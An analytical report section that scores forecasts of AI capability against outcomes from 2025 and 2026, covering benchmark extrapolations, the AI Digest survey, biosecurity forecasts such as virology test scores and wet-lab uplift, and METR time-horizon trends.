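A 2024 study by David Owen related training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large set of varied language tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues' summary, Owen could predict overall performance but not performance on individual tasks. This is a problem for threshold forecasting because a dangerous-capability evaluation is closer to a single task than to a broad average.

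Average scores are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks, partly because models start to solve different tasks at different times, so the average rises gradually. The score on a single task can stay near zero through many models, and scores near zero are a very poor basis for a trend. Suppose the best model solved one question on a 100-question test last year, and this year's best solves two. A straight line in log-odds reaches 80% in 7.5 years. If this year's model had solved three, the line would reach 80% in 4.3 years, over three years sooner. For models that scored 40% last year and 50% this year, one more correct answer this year would move the date by about five months.

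AI Digest ran a survey asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. When it opened, the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark was 2%. While it was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 percentage points below the eventual result of 40.7%, and the median afterwards was about 10 points above it. The median of all the forecasts, 40%, was close to the result partly because these errors offset each other.

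### Survey forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's survey had 421 respondents, recruited mostly through social media and AI Digest's newsletter. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 allow a direct comparison with the statistical forecasts:

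| Test | Pimpale and colleagues, high elicitation | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (low elicitation) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | – | 40% | 40.7% |

People and fitted curves made similar errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but people did much better on RE-Bench. Many respondents who gave high RE-Bench forecasts expected reasoning models to help with that kind of task, and a curve fitted to older models couldn't account for this. On Cybench, some respondents reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Others called the test hard without extending the trend in its scores.

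Respondents could also give 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the outcome, with an average of 81%. This average is close to the ideal 80%, but it is limited evidence of good calibration because the survey had only five outcomes to predict and fewer than half of the respondents gave usable intervals.

The survey also asked about the thresholds in OpenAI's framework, which had four risk levels at the time. Respondents estimated the chance that each category would move up a level by the end of 2025.

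| Category | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. These three resolved forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. Three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill, but the median forecaster was less confident than the outcome warranted in every case, and thought the change in biology unlikely. Many people doubted that models could help design new threats or give novices much help, either of which would have been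 enough to reach the high level.

These outcomes depend on OpenAI's decisions as well as on what its models can do. A company may raise a risk level as a precaution or drop a category, as OpenAI did with persuasion. A forecaster who wants to predict ability should therefore also choose a fixed test and score to forecast.

AI Digest has repeated the exercise for 2026. The new survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes.

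### Opposite errors in biology

The largest error in the record concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting of laboratory experiments. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most participants expected this only after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

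*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Part of the forecasting error came from misjudging current models, because participants were guessing how those models would do on a new test. A developer could have learned more by running a few models on it.

When forecasters predicted how much AI models would help people in practice, rather than how well the models would score on tests, their estimates were too high. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in mid-2025 in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had several language models, including some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

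In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All, median | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to 5 of 76 people and 4 of 77, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. But the 95% Wilson interval for the group with language models runs from about 2% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' median forecast of 16%.

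After the forecasters saw the results, their median prediction was that 11% of novices with language models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2030. They had no date to predict, but by their revised view, the 27% they had expected in 2025 was more than four years too early.

The two studies are good evidence that a developer shouldn't use one date for both kinds of ability. Models reached expert scores on written troubleshooting years before most experts expected, but models from about the same time did not measurably help novices with hands-on lab work.

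One individual forecaster did well at predicting when models would cross a formal threshold. *AI and Biological Risk*, written soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, gave late 2025 as the median date for models that could help novices obtain known biological weapons, a capability it equates with OpenAI's High threshold. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 had met that threshold by the end of the year. However, the forecaster was predicting only a few months ahead, and OpenAI had already said that its models were close. The same forecaster expected that by late 2026 models would be able to help experts develop new biological weapons, which corresponds to OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI still classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High in November 2026, so this forecast looks likely to be too early.

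### Forecasts of time horizons

Most of the recent forecasts of time horizons have predicted dates that were too late, even though these should be easier to forecast because METR has tracked them for years. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four leading models released in 2025, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, were one to three months ahead of METR's original trend, in which time horizons double every seven months.

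The gap then grew. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. From there, the original trend would take 27 months to reach 40 hours, in the spring of 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours by September 2026, about a year and a half sooner, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. So a trend that is off by only a month or two for its first few models can still be far off for a distant threshold.

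On 14 January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

By March she thought this was much too low. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

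If Astra's 40-hour figure is right and the doubling time was 3.6 months, models passed 24 hours around midsummer, about six months earlier than Cotra forecast. At the same rate, 40 hours in September would become roughly 80 by the end of December, so her revised guess may prove slightly too high. She did better on the ECI, where her January median for the top score at the end of 2026 was 169 and two models had reached that score by October.

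A shorter extrapolation also did better. *AI and Biological Risk* started from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, assumed it would double every four months, and predicted that models would reach eight hours around April 2026. Opus 4.6 appears to have passed eight hours in February, though METR's estimate for that model is very uncertain.

Scores on other tests can also predict a time horizon before METR measures it. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used ability scores from an item response model to predict a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos. METR's estimate a month later was at least 16 hours. This is a good result, but METR's interval was so wide that many other predictions would have fallen within it too. Donahue also started from the scores of a finished model, which is easier than predicting when such a model will exist.

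Some people expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt recalls finding the case for very fast progress reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, was also too early on one measure. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out in August 2025 that the scenario put SWE-bench Verified scores at 85% by the end of that month, while the best model scored about 75%.

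### Benchmark forecasts and real work

An accurate forecast of benchmark results can still mislead readers about how well models do the work the benchmark is meant to represent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well their models do employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons inferred from models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on real work, and 41 times as long as those Google measured.

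A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If a threshold is about real research, a forecast from benchmark time horizons could be a year and a half early even if it predicts the benchmark perfectly. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would make the error larger.

The comparison probably overstates the gap because some tasks at work are impossible as set, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of tasks of every length are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any length. A comparison at 50% would be less affected. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models do worse on open-ended tasks, so some of the gap is very likely real.

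### Errors in months

The next table lists the forecasts whose dates can be roughly compared with what happened. "Late" means that models reached the forecast level before the forecast date, which leaves a developer with less time than it planned for. The errors for Cybench and OSWorld assume that the log-odds of success rose steadily through 2025.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error in months |
|---|---|---|
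| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by August 2025 | 80.9% at the end of 2025 | More than 4 early |
| Pimpale and colleagues: 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 | 80.9% at the end of 2025 | Early, size unknown |
| Pimpale and colleagues: 66% on Cybench by January 2026 | 82% at the end of 2025 | About 5 late |
| Pimpale and colleagues: expert level on RE-Bench in December 2026 | By November 2025 | At least 13 late |
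| AI Digest survey: 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | 82% | About 6 late |
| AI Digest survey: 60% on OSWorld by the end of 2025 | 72.6% | About 3 late |
| AI Digest survey: 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | About 0 |
| Williams and colleagues' participants: AI matches top virologists after 2030 | By April 2025 | At least 57 late |
| Parry and colleagues' participants: 27% of novices succeed with mid-2025 models | 5.2% | Early, probably by more than 48 |
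| *AI and Biological Risk*: High threshold in biology in late 2025 | By the end of 2025 | About 0 |
| *AI and Biological Risk*: eight-hour time horizon in April 2026 | February 2026 | About 2 late |
| Cotra: 24-hour time horizon at the end of 2026 | Around midsummer 2026 | About 6 late |

Forecasts for tests that a computer can score have tended to predict crossings too late, usually by two to six months when made about a year ahead. The main exception is SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already high and many tasks were faulty. Faster growth since 2024 explains much of the error, and difficulty drift may have added to it by making some tests easier for newer models. In the one good comparison for practical laboratory work, forecasts predicted crossings far too early.

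The table also makes forecasts look too late more often than they are, because those with distant dates can so far be scored only as too late. A forecast of "after 2030" is already wrong if models have reached the threshold, but nobody can show that it was too early until after 2030. A fair tally would include every forecast from the day it was made, even those still unresolved.

Only four of these forecasts concern levels at which a developer had promised stronger safeguards: the High threshold in biology, shown in the table, and the three OpenAI risk levels in AI Digest's survey. All four came from human judgement. Cybench and RE-Bench measure relevant skills, but no developer had promised stronger safeguards at the scores people predicted. Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations came closer, with predictions by professional forecasters. Predictions like these can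 be scored only if the developer keeps running the same evaluations on new models and publishes the results.
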